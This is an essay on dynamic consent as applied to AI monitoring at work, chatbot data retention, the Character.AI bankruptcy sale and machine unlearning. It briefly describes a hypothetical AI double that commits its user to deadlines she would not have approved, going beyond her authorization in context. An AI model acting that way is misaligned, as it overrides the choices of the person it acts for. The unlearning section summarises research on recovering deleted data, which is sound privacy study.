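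This answers the objection for CHRIS, largely because CHRIS doesn't ask people about every study. It asks for broad consent to the aims of the research and specific consent to a few matters such as sharing. In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) reserve the term for a stricter model, in which researchers seek each donor's permission for every new study. They doubt that this model respects autonomy any better than broad consent. If broad consent could never be sufficiently informed, researchers would have to refuse it even from people who wanted to give it. A study they cite found that most German cancer patients preferred broad consent.

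Bruns and Winkler also distinguish between informing people about a study and asking them to approve it. A biobank could tell donors about each new project and leave them free to withdraw, without requiring a response each time. The Australian figures fit this well, since participants may have cared more about being informed than about deciding. In both projects, about 60% of those who made choices wanted to hear whenever someone shared their data, but hardly anyone acted on what they heard.

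Surveys that cover only permission may not capture the effort of answering repeated requests. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39% of respondents wanted a biobank to ask them about each new project, and only 18% wanted it to ask just once. The biobank was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to answer any of its requests.

Even with notice and a right to withdraw, a donor who objects to commercial use has to give up the university research she supports if the only way to refuse is to leave. This would be a common problem, since more than half of CTRL's users had not agreed to commercial use. Asking for a few separate permissions at the start would solve most of it.

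Another compromise is meta consent, which asks people in advance how they want researchers to ask them. Someone might give broad consent for public research on their hospital records but require a separate request for anything commercial. Ploug and Holm (2017) tried this in Denmark with a smartphone app, in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*. People in eight focus groups in Quebec also supported the idea, according to *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, provided that society found the default settings acceptable. That condition matters because most people in the Australian screening study got the default without ever opening the page where they could change it.

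European law is moving toward having institutions decide how health data is reused. Under the European Health Data Space, whose main rules on such reuse apply from 2029, public bodies will issue permits for research on health records. In *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, Ferreira (2026) expects dynamic consent to make such large systems more transparent rather than authorize them, and to matter most where people contribute data themselves, for example through a health app.

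### Asking afterward

Dynamic consent depends on researchers being able to ask before they collect anything, but in some research, asking first would spoil the result. For example, people who know that a psychologist is testing whether they will return a lost wallet are likely to return it.

In the United States, federal rules let an ethics committee waive consent for some of these studies if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must debrief participants by giving them the relevant information afterward. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive participants only if the research has significant value and no workable honest alternative. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause pain or severe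 distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

Debriefing ends the false belief Benn objected to, but it can't restore the choice people would have made beforehand. The right to withdraw their data gives them a later, more limited choice. For that choice to have any effect, researchers have to keep each person's data identifiable and delay publication until the person has had time to respond.

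Letting people withdraw their data after the debriefing can also distort the findings. Suppose researchers secretly observe 200 people who find a wallet, and 60 keep it. If half of those 60 withdraw their data and nobody else does, the researchers will find that 30 out of 170 people kept the wallet, or 18% instead of 30%. They can report how many people withdrew, so that readers know the true figure may be higher. Most researchers would find this annoying, but it is reasonable to expect them to accept it, since they watched people without asking.

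In 2012, Facebook ran an experiment without these safeguards. For one week it changed how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, to see whether their own posts would become more positive or negative. When Adam Kramer and colleagues published the results in 2014, they argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy. After a public outcry, the journal printed a statement of concern that the experiment may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. When the week ended, Facebook could have shown each user a short explanation with a button to remove their data. Even if thousands had used it, enough data would have remained for the analysis.

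## Adapting dynamic consent to continuous AI observation

Facebook's experiment lasted a week, so a single explanation at the end could have covered it. The insurance clerk's screenshots have no end date, so she would need permissions she could change while the program runs. Dynamic consent offers these, but few people have tried it outside medical research. Chockalingam, Kvalvik and Sarshar (2025), in *A Position on Rethinking HCI Practices in Dynamic Consent*, reviewed 30 studies of dynamic consent, 27 of them about health.

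### What changes outside the biobank

A biobank that asked a donor about every new study might contact her a few times a year. A program that monitors a clerk at work makes a new record every few minutes, and any of them might show something the clerk would rather keep private, such as her bank balance or a message from her sister. Lee and Lee (2021) draw the same contrast in *Dynamic Consent for Sensor-Driven Research* between biomedical studies, which collect data periodically in controlled settings, and phones and wearables, which collect it continuously in everyday life.

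Biobanks can't foresee every use of a sample either, but a committee usually reviews each new use. An employer can use a language model to ask a new question about a year of old screenshots in an afternoon. Pistilli and Trevelin retell how the American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. People don't expect to reveal anything by buying cotton balls. A father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant.

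Monitoring also captures people who never agreed to it. Biobanks have a version of this problem, because a blood sample reveals something about the donor's relatives, but monitoring a clerk's screen records information about customers and colleagues all day. A man who tells a chatbot about his marriage is also telling it about his wife. Neither he nor the clerk can consent for these other people.

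The largest difference between biobank research and workplace monitoring is power. Dynamic consent relies on people being free to withdraw. Biobank donors have that freedom because the biobank can't dismiss them and they lose very little by leaving, but a clerk monitored by an employer may not.

### Forty questions a day

Suppose an AI assistant watches a clerk's screen, meets 40 new situations a day and asks her permission each time. If each request takes her 10 seconds, she spends nearly seven minutes a day answering them. Over 365 days she answers 14,600 requests, which takes about 40 hours, a full working week. CTRL, the Australian consent website, asked 17 questions, fewer than half as many as the assistant would ask in a day.

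Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) recorded what apps did on 36 people's Android phones for a week and counted 27 million uses of a permission, or more than 100,000 per person per day. They asked the owners about a sample of these uses. At least 80% of the owners would have blocked one or more, and overall they wanted to block over a third of the sample. Nobody could answer 100,000 questions a day, so phones typically ask once and treat the answer as permanent.

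People pay little attention even to occasional requests. Android used to list an app's permissions before installation, and Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012) found that 17% of people looked at the list. Only 3% of those they surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Cookie banners have similar problems. In a small experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) removed the button for refusing cookies from the first screen, and the share of people who consented rose by more than 20 percentage points, though their opinion of tracking presumably hadn't changed.

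Pistilli and Trevelin call the result consent fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop thinking about them and agree. Suppose the clerk would refuse one in every 100 of the assistant's requests, or 146 a year, if she considered each one properly. If she soon reads only one request in ten and approves the rest, she will refuse about 15 of those 146 and approve the other 131, and her employer will have a record of her agreeing to each one.

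The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that better notices can't fix "privacy self-management", his name for the usual approach of leaving people to protect themselves by reading notices and making choices. Too many organizations collect data for anyone to manage them all. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Solove also noted that harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless separately, and that people have to weigh this distant risk against an immediate benefit. He opposed having the law make every decision for people, since that would override choices they are entitled to make.

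Solove's objection is very strong against asking the clerk about individual screenshots. Each one is trivial, but a year of them shows when she was ill and how her pace has changed. The objection is weaker against questions such as whether the company may use her screen records to judge her performance. That question is about the accumulated record, and she can answer it without assessing any one screenshot.

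### Switches that hardly anyone uses

Lee and Lee, of KAIST in South Korea, tried dynamic consent with sensors that collected data continuously. For four weeks, 23 students ran an app on their phones and wore two devices that measured their heart rate and activity. The data recorded by the app included their location, app use, typing patterns and the times of their calls and texts, but not the content of those calls and texts. The students could turn off any type of data at any time. A survey every evening reminded them of this and asked whether they had changed a setting.

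They rarely had, and when they did, it was usually because of exams or low batteries. In interviews, one student said they had wanted to hide their location in a hurry but gave up because the list of settings was too long. Another had never touched the settings because the offer of control made the researchers seem trustworthy. A third sometimes wanted to turn off location tracking but worried about losing pay, although Lee and Lee had explained that there was no penalty. If that promise didn't reassure a paid volunteer, a similar one is unlikely to reassure someone whose salary is at stake.

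Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *PriviAware*, tried to make the choices easier. Their 58 participants could explore charts and maps of their own data, and half could also set filters that deleted whatever the phone had collected at certain times or places. In interviews, people with the filters said they felt more in control, but some found it tiring to keep setting them, and one was upset at having forgotten to set one. The questionnaires showed no reliable difference in privacy concern between the groups. Everyone could also stop the collection completely, but none of the 20 people interviewed had done so, and many thought it would be selfish.

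In *The Influence of Transparency and Control on the Willingness of Data Sharing*, Bemmann, Windl and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of seeing the data from the effect of controlling it. They randomly assigned people to one of four versions of an app that would log their phone use for a week. The table covers the 227 people who said they were willing to install it.

| Version of the app | Willing to install | Installed it |
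|---|---|---|
| No extra features | 56 | 67.9% |
| Could view the logged data | 57 | 47.4% |
| Could pause the logging | 51 | 84.3% |
| Could do both | 63 | 66.7% |

Offering a pause control attracted people, but 74 of the 85 who had one never used it. Offering people only a view of their data seems to have put them off. This resembles the laboratory finding that employees who knew exactly when their employer was monitoring them felt less in control. Bemmann and colleagues see their result as good news for developers, who can offer control without losing data, and the clerk's employer could do the same.

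Participants who could view their data did so about 15 times in the week, far more often than CTRL's users returned to its website, but they seldom acted on it. *Towards Effective, Consent Based Control of Personal Data* (Whitley, 2013), an early argument for using dynamic consent beyond biobanks, offers an explanation. Someone who withdraws consent usually loses a benefit at once and gains protection from a harm that may be years away or never happen. People tend to undervalue the distant gain, so they leave things as they are.

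People set limits on how their data is used when they have to decide at the start. Wildemann and Ambach had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming votes and then decide whether to donate the conversation to train a public AI model. Half of them first had to answer four questions about what they would share, for what purpose, where it would be stored and for how long. About nine in ten agreed to donate, with or without the questions. But 68% of those who answered the questions restricted the data to academic research, and 60% wanted it deleted once the research was finished. The donation was simulated and most participants trusted the project, so the study is a poor guide to what people would allow an employer. It does show that people who agree to share their data may want limits that a yes-or-no question would not record.

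### Microsoft Recall

Recall, a feature of some Windows computers, is much like the clerk's program, except that the user sees the record. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later search for something they half remember. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default. Security researchers soon showed that other software could read what an early version had stored. Microsoft made Recall opt-in that June and postponed the release until April 2025, adding encryption and a sign-in check. Users can pause it and exclude particular apps and websites. On a work computer, the employer can make Recall available, but only the employee can start saving pictures.

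Changing the default to opt-in probably protected more people than the pause button did. If most people leave their settings alone, most will have no pictures saved.

A Recall user's choice to opt in doesn't protect the people who write to them, since those people can't tell whether Recall is running. In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, which protected both sides of a conversation without asking either of them. Recall's own filter for sensitive information is less dependable because it has to recognize the information first. When Tom's Hardware tested a preview version in December 2024, Recall saved a credit card number typed into a plain text window.

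### Recording visits to the doctor

Many doctors now use AI software that listens to a visit and drafts the notes. A visit has a beginning and an end, unlike a clerk's working day, so there is an obvious time to ask for consent. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a study of 103 patients and 18 clinicians at a large American medical center. About 75% of the patients were comfortable with the software, compared with 82% when they had basic information about it.

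Patients were less willing to consent when they were told more. Katharine Lawrence and colleagues (2025) found that only 55% would consent once they knew about the AI's features, how it stored data and which companies were involved. A clinic that wants a high consent rate therefore has a reason to keep its explanation short. The study measured what patients said they would do. Actual refusal rates are hard to find, partly because some clinics that ask for consent don't record how many patients say no.

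Patients also expected to hold back about mental health, sexual health and illegal activity. A patient who agreed to be recorded during a visit about a sore knee may regret it ten minutes later, when the doctor asks about drinking. Asking the doctor to stop recording would reveal that she has something sensitive to say. Doctors could avoid this by pausing the software for every patient before they ask such questions.

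TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* reports that researchers recommended asking for consent at several points and letting patients accept recording for some kinds of visit and refuse it for others. Two requests per appointment would mean ten a year for someone with five appointments. It is unknown whether this approach would reduce self-censorship. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a British review of 27 papers found little evidence about the risks of AI scribes relative to how quickly American doctors have adopted them.

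### A design for the insurance clerk

Suppose the clerk's employer wants to give its staff real control over monitoring, in addition to any legal limits. It could collect four types of data, for five purposes, and send the results to any of four recipients. If it asked the clerk about every combination, she would face 80 choices. The employer should instead have to name the combinations it wants, perhaps six, and start with all of them switched off.

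An employee might let a monitoring program use her screenshots to suggest ways of saving time, provided that only she sees the suggestions, but refuse to let her manager use the same screenshots to rate her. Consenting to each purpose separately works only if the employer describes each one narrowly, because "improving operations" could cover almost anything. It also can't make a manager who saw the screenshots while training her forget them when he writes her appraisal.

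Software can enforce some of a person's consent choices. Baramashetru, Giannini and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language that attaches a person's identity and a set of purposes to each piece of personal data. The person's permissions specify which organization may collect, use, store or transfer the data, and for which purpose. The software determines in advance which permissions a procedure needs and runs it only if the person's current choices grant all of them. In one example, a laboratory may run tests on a patient's data, but the software stops it from passing the results to a central database. The software could not detect that an employer had labeled performance rating as "training", or that someone had photographed a screen.

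A sign on the clerk's screen could show when the program is recording and who will receive the result. The clerk will probably stop noticing it after a few weeks, and the customer on the phone can't see it. The employer would have to tell customers separately, or configure the program to leave them out.

A pause button helps when an employee knows that something private is coming. A second button could delete the last ten minutes if something private happens unexpectedly. Judging from the sensor studies, few people would use either button, and an employee's manager might notice the gaps if she did. The buttons are still worth having, but the employer shouldn't treat her not pressing them as consent.

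Permissions that expire make better use of people's tendency to do nothing. Bart Custers proposed expiry dates for consent in 2016, in an article that Pistilli and Trevelin cite. If each of the clerk's permissions lasted six months, the recording would stop unless she renewed it. An employer could get around this by sending reminders until she gave in, or by raising the subject at her annual appraisal. The employer should get one request per renewal, and her manager shouldn't send it.

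Between renewals, the program would ask her again only if the purpose or the recipient changed. Six permissions renewed twice a year make 12 requests, and four changes would bring the total to 16, one fewer than in CTRL. At two minutes each, they would take her about half an hour a year instead of 40 hours. But a software update might start to infer from the same screenshots, for the same stated purpose, that she is depressed, and this would not trigger a new request. The employer should therefore also have to ask before the program draws a new kind of conclusion about her.

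A promise not to penalize refusal is the part most likely to fail, as the student who feared losing pay suggests. Keeping individual choices from managers would help. The company could also publish how employees who refuse fare compared with their colleagues. Suppose 40 of its clerks have refused monitoring and it promotes 20% of all clerks in a year. At that rate, about eight of the 40 would be promoted, and chance alone would produce three or fewer only about 3% of the time. A result that low would deserve an investigation, though the people who refuse might differ from the others in some relevant way. An office of ten would be too small for the comparison to show anything.

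Finally, the clerk could read a log of who opened her records, when and why. People would probably look at it, at least while it was new, judging by the participants who kept checking their phone data. The log would show her that her manager had opened a summary, but not what he concluded from it. The log would be most useful if she could challenge an entry and get an answer from someone other than her manager.

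### What should stay compulsory

The usual argument for making chatbot safety checks compulsory is that the people they are meant to find would be the first to refuse them. The same argument applies to some monitoring at work. An insurance company could divide its monitoring as follows.

| Function | Optional? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging who opens which customer file | No | Anyone misusing the files would refuse |
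| Scanning for malicious software | No | One unprotected computer endangers the rest |
| Recording calls where the law requires it | No | The employer has no choice either |
| Suggesting ways for the clerk to save time | Yes | It works for those who want it |
| Sending a daily summary to her manager | Yes | He can judge her by her finished work |
| Training AI models on her screen | Yes | Volunteers can provide examples |

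Some of the idlest employees would probably be the first to refuse a daily summary, and employers will object to the fifth row for that reason. But an employer can detect idleness without the summary, because an idle clerk, unlike someone who secretly copies customer files, leaves unprocessed claims as evidence.

Compulsory monitoring should not appear among the choices. If a clerk has to tick a box accepting file logging before she can start work, she learns that the boxes mean nothing and may treat the optional ones the same way. It would be more honest for the company to tell her that it logs file access and why. The company also has to keep this log separate from the data she chooses to share, or the log will gradually become another measure of how hard she works.

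### Letting software answer for you

The burden of constant consent requests would mostly disappear if software answered them. The simplest kind follows rules that the person writes. Lee and Lee suggest a rule that turns off heart-rate tracking when the wearer arrives home. Other software learns from past answers. In a 2017 study of 131 Android users by Wijesekera and colleagues, a program predicted people's privacy decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. It made about a quarter as many errors as a phone that asks only the first time an app requests a permission.

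If software were equally accurate on the clerk's 14,600 requests, it would still answer about 467 of them wrongly each year, or more than one a day. Some of these mistakes would block something harmless, and others would share something she wanted to keep private. The software may also be less accurate than average in unusual situations, because it learns from ordinary days. For example, it would have little relevant data when she received her first message from a cancer clinic.

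A language model could interpret that message, but it would need a great deal of information about the clerk to predict how she would feel about sharing it. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that model a particular person's mind to predict what they would do or to act for them. They imagine a designer, Maya, whose AI double answers her email and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. The double stays within the broad permission she gave it but does something she would not have approved in context, which they call an authorization gap. A consent assistant could make the same kind of mistake if the clerk let it share "work-related" information and it passed on a calendar that included her hospital appointments.

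Bonagiri and colleagues want separate permissions for collecting someone's data, modeling their mind and acting on their behalf. The consent assistant would therefore need the clerk's consent before it could manage her other permissions. Her employer would also be more interested in the assistant's record of what she prefers to hide than in most of the screenshots. If the employer supplied the assistant, she would have good reason to suspect that its mistakes would favor the employer.

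People can still make a decision by delegating it, as they do when they instruct a lawyer. A reasonable arrangement would let a clerk's AI assistant refuse monitoring requests by itself but require it to ask her before agreeing to anything new. She can usually correct a mistaken refusal the next day, but she may never get back information that the assistant shared by mistake. If every clerk's assistant refused by default, a refusal would reveal nothing about the clerk, which would remove much of the pressure to accept monitoring in order to look diligent. The employer could ban such assistants from its computers, so the clerks would probably need a law or a collective agreement to protect them.

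### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that consent can work for generative AI, whoever gives it. They imagine a voice actor who lets a company use recordings of her voice to narrate audiobooks. The resulting model could also produce her voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The possible outputs are endless, so her consent can't be fully informed. They add that consent can reduce a person's later freedom. For example, the clerk might agree to let a model learn from her work and then find that her employer uses the model to set a pace she can't keep up.

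If the argument requires people to foresee every result, it would also rule out consent to surgery. A patient who agrees to an operation knows what kind of thing the surgeon will do and roughly what could go wrong, but not exactly what the surgeon will find. The voice actor can likewise agree to audiobooks without imagining every sentence, if the company must ask her again before using her voice for anything else.

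Pistilli and Trevelin themselves mention Catherine Flick's account of consent, which supports this reply. Drawing on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, Flick treats consent as waiving particular expectations. The clerk can normally expect that nobody is looking at her screen. If she waives that expectation so that a program can suggest ways to save time, it still holds for every other purpose. On this view, she hasn't permitted a use that nobody foresaw, and her employer can't claim that she accepted it without realizing.

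Dynamic consent protects an employee better against new uses of her data than against what people learn from the uses she has allowed. Suppose she lets her manager see an hourly summary of her work so that he can balance the team's workload. He notices that she has become slow in the mornings and guesses that she is pregnant. He has used the summary only for its permitted purpose, and he can't unlearn what he noticed. A more detailed consent form would not have prevented this, but a weekly total would have let him balance the workload without revealing that she was slow in the mornings.

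The argument is most convincing when a company wants data to train a general-purpose model. "Training AI" describes a technique, and the finished model may do thousands of things for people the clerk will never meet. Her employer could ask for permission to train a model that does one job, such as filling in claim forms, and promise to use the data for nothing else. If it needs a more general model, it would do better to pay people to make recordings for that purpose, with invented customers and no real messages.

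## What withdrawing consent can undo

An employer can stop recording a clerk's screen as soon as she withdraws permission, but by then it may have copied the recordings, trained a model on them or used them to deny her a promotion. Undoing each of these requires different people and a different amount of time.

Suppose on 1 March the 14-year-old asks a chatbot to help him finish a song about burning down his school. The chatbot company's software flags the request. The monitoring app on his phone also detects it and alerts his mother, who rings the school. A counselor opens a file and calls the police, and two officers visit that evening, read the song and leave. On 11 March the boy says he no longer accepts the app, and his mother, now embarrassed, withdraws her permission as well.

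### Stopping the collection

His mother can delete the app in a minute. The boy can look for it in his phone's settings, though an app designed to stay hidden may be hard to find. He could also type something that used to trigger an alert and ask his mother whether she gets one. An alert would show that the app is still running, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that it is gone, because these systems sometimes miss things.

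Withdrawing consent has ended only the monitoring that depended on it. The chatbot company will keep scanning his conversations as long as he uses the service, because it offers no way to refuse safety checks. His school may keep scanning what he writes in his school account. If a friend's parents have installed a similar app, it can still read whatever he sends to that friend.

### Deleting the records

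By 11 March, the chatbot company, the app's maker, the school and the police may all have some record of the song, and his mother has an alert in her inbox.

If the family lives in Europe, the GDPR gives the boy a right to erasure. An organization must delete his data if, for example, it relied on his consent, he has withdrawn it and no other legal ground applies. It normally has a month to respond, or three for complicated requests. It must also tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. According to the regulation's preamble, this right matters especially for people who agreed as children without fully understanding the risks, and they can still use it as adults.

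An organization can refuse to delete data it needs to meet a legal obligation, carry out an official task, or bring or defend a legal claim, among other exceptions. The app's maker relied on consent, so it would have few grounds to refuse. The chatbot company could say it scans conversations because of its legitimate interest in safety. Withdrawing consent would then have no effect, and the boy would have to object instead. A state school can often rely on its duty to protect pupils, and the police follow separate rules. His mother can keep a screenshot for as long as she likes, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities.

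In the United States, the federal law on children's data does not cover 14-year-olds, so they depend on state law. Many states have no general right to deletion.

Companies also delete conversations on their own schedules. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Anthropic also allows itself 30 days, but it can keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot said that the company kept conversations seen by human reviewers for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted them. The messages a user most wants to delete may therefore be the ones a company keeps longest. If the chatbot company used Anthropic's limits, it could hold the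 song until the boy is 16 and the score until he is 21.

People who withdraw consent can check whether their data was deleted by asking each organization for a copy of what it holds about them, before and after the deletion. An empty second reply would show that the organization found nothing under their name, but it could still have a backup or a copy that no longer carries their name.

### When a court stops the deletion

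On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The software developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered even temporary chats, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. When users deleted an ordinary ChatGPT conversation that summer, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI stored a copy separately.

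The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to save new material on 26 September 2025. But OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts connected with websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the saved data. If a teenager in Dublin and another in Boston had deleted the same message on the same day in July 2025, OpenAI could therefore have been required to keep only the Boston teenager's copy, and neither teenager could have seen the difference.

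The publishers also wanted to examine the conversations. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the court eventually ordered the company to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld that order on 5 January 2026 and that OpenAI complied. Identifying details are harder to remove from a conversation than from a table of figures. A song that describes a particular school and a teacher's car could identify the boy to anyone who knows them, even without a name.

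### When the company changes hands

Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, therapists and fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It offered to sell its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also offered for sale the risk scores it had given to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

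Users had reason to expect that their chats would not be sold without their permission. The privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", although a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called it "ambiguous" about chat histories. The office also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that, when asked whether it would share a conversation, answered, "Not without your explicit permission". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes the office's filing.

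The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million, and its contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, Brinsa reports. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the contract did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use or transfer the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer could also ignore users' deletion requests. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told reporters that bankruptcy was a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

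The court imposed some checks on the sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review it and made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which Character.AI published on 2 December. The company says chat histories will move with the platform so that existing users can still open them, and that the buyer will not receive accounts or associated data from users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

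Excluding minors improves on the original terms, but it can only work for accounts the company knows belong to minors. The states told the court that children had used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so Brinsa expects many of their chats to be archived as adults' chats. If 5% of the roughly 19 million accounts registered to American adults belonged to minors, about 950,000 children's accounts would still go to the buyer. According to the announcement, the buyer is "committed" to Character.AI's privacy standards, but a user could not enforce that commitment as easily as a condition in the court's order.

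Character.AI has a point about continuity, since some users value their old conversations and deleting everything would take those away. But the buyer could keep each history locked until its owner next logs in and agrees to the transfer, then delete whatever nobody has claimed after a year. An email that lets users opt out would protect far fewer people. Phillips's *The Ticker Tape* compares this case with the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, when about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers asked it to delete their data. That is a strong response for a consent system, but most customers still did not ask.

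The sale also includes AI models. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has established how the company built the models, because it may have had no right to the data it used. Leaving a child's chats out of the sale does not remove what a model has learned from them.

### Removing data from a trained model

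Deleting the conversation after ten days may be soon enough to keep the boy's song out of a model. Developers assemble training data before a training run begins, so a conversation deleted in time is never included. If a model has already been trained on the song, there are three ways to remove its influence.

The developer can retrain the model from scratch without the song. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, call this exact unlearning and consider it infeasible for large language models because it means repeating the whole training run. The developer can more easily leave the song out of its next model, but the boy would then have to wait until it retired the old one.

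The second way is to train the model in separable parts. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the training data into pieces, training a separate small model on each piece and combining the models' answers. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model trained on their data. With 20 pieces, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. But if 50 people withdraw and each person's data is in one randomly chosen piece, the developer can expect to retrain about 92% of the models (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Each small model also learns from less data, and large language models get much of their ability from training on a great deal of data at once.

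Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the finished model. Training changes a model's internal numbers to make the training text more likely. The simplest unlearning method does the reverse for the text it should forget. It looks for numbers that maximize

error on the text to forget + λ × performance on a sample of other text,

where λ sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping the model useful. This is far cheaper than retraining, but it comes with no guarantee that the information has gone.

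Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five such methods. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, trained a language model to memorize these details, and then made it forget some of them. After one common method, the model typically answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of those postcodes by repeatedly picking the letter or digit the model rated least likely, because the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

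Some conditions of the test made the answers easier to recover. The researchers could see inside the model, knew which questions to ask and had deliberately made it memorize the answers. A model is much less likely to memorize a song that appears only once in its training data. But Hu and colleagues used a very simple technique, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

Goel and colleagues looked for subtler traces. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether the passage it was processing came from data the model was supposed to have unlearned. The classifier could still do this after all the major unlearning methods they tried. This shows that a trace of the data remained, but not that anyone could reconstruct the text from it.

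Ordinary technical changes may also bring information back. Developers often compress a model, storing its internal numbers less precisely so it can run on cheaper hardware. Khan and Sohel (2026) found in *DurableUn* that compression to four bits per number restored forgotten content in models that had passed a deletion audit, while compression to eight bits did not. None of the seven methods they compared combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. But the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall low after four-bit compression, at about 6 out of 100 for news articles and 1 out of 100 for books. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered few of their invented private details.

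Unlearning can draw attention to the person who asked for it. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that teach a model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject. By asking about many names and detecting traces of refusal, the researchers identified every forgotten subject and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. Their attack needed the data the model was allowed to keep, which an outsider would not usually have.

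If researchers retrain an "unlearned" model on related material until it gives the right answer, it may simply have learned the answer again, so the recovery doesn't prove that unlearning failed. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the forgotten data. There is evidence that the "unlearned" model had kept something only if it consistently reaches the right answer faster than the other model.

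These tests are a good reason to distrust a company whose only proof of unlearning is that its chatbot no longer repeats the data. That is also all the boy can test, by asking the chatbot for his song. A dated record showing that the company deleted the conversation before it assembled its training data would be better evidence, and much cheaper to produce than an audit of the model.

Regulators can also make a company destroy a model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. A regulator would find it much harder to justify destroying a chatbot with millions of users because of one boy's song. The copies in files and inboxes probably matter more for him.

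### Repairing what people did

The boy's mother can delete the alert, but she, the counselor and the police officers will still know what it contained. Repair at this stage therefore means correcting records and people's impressions.

In the United States, federal law lets parents see their child's school records within 45 days of asking, and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school still refuses after a hearing, the parents can add their own statement to the file, but they have no general right to make the school destroy the file. Rules on sealing or erasing police records vary by state. The family can check that the school made a correction by asking to see the file again, but they can't check what teachers say to one another this way.

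Corrections work better when they explain what happened. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read in reports about a warehouse fire that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. They often kept using the paint and gas to explain the fire, but less often when the correction included another cause. The counselor should therefore write that the boy was finishing a song, instead of just "no further action", and tell this to everyone who heard about the police visit. That note may help him more than deleting the file, because deletion would leave only people's memories of a threat against the school.

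Ending monitoring may not restore the way people behaved before it began. Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units that used radio tags to record whether individual staff cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose sharply when monitoring started, then gradually declined. When several units later stopped monitoring individuals, their compliance fell below its pre-monitoring level.

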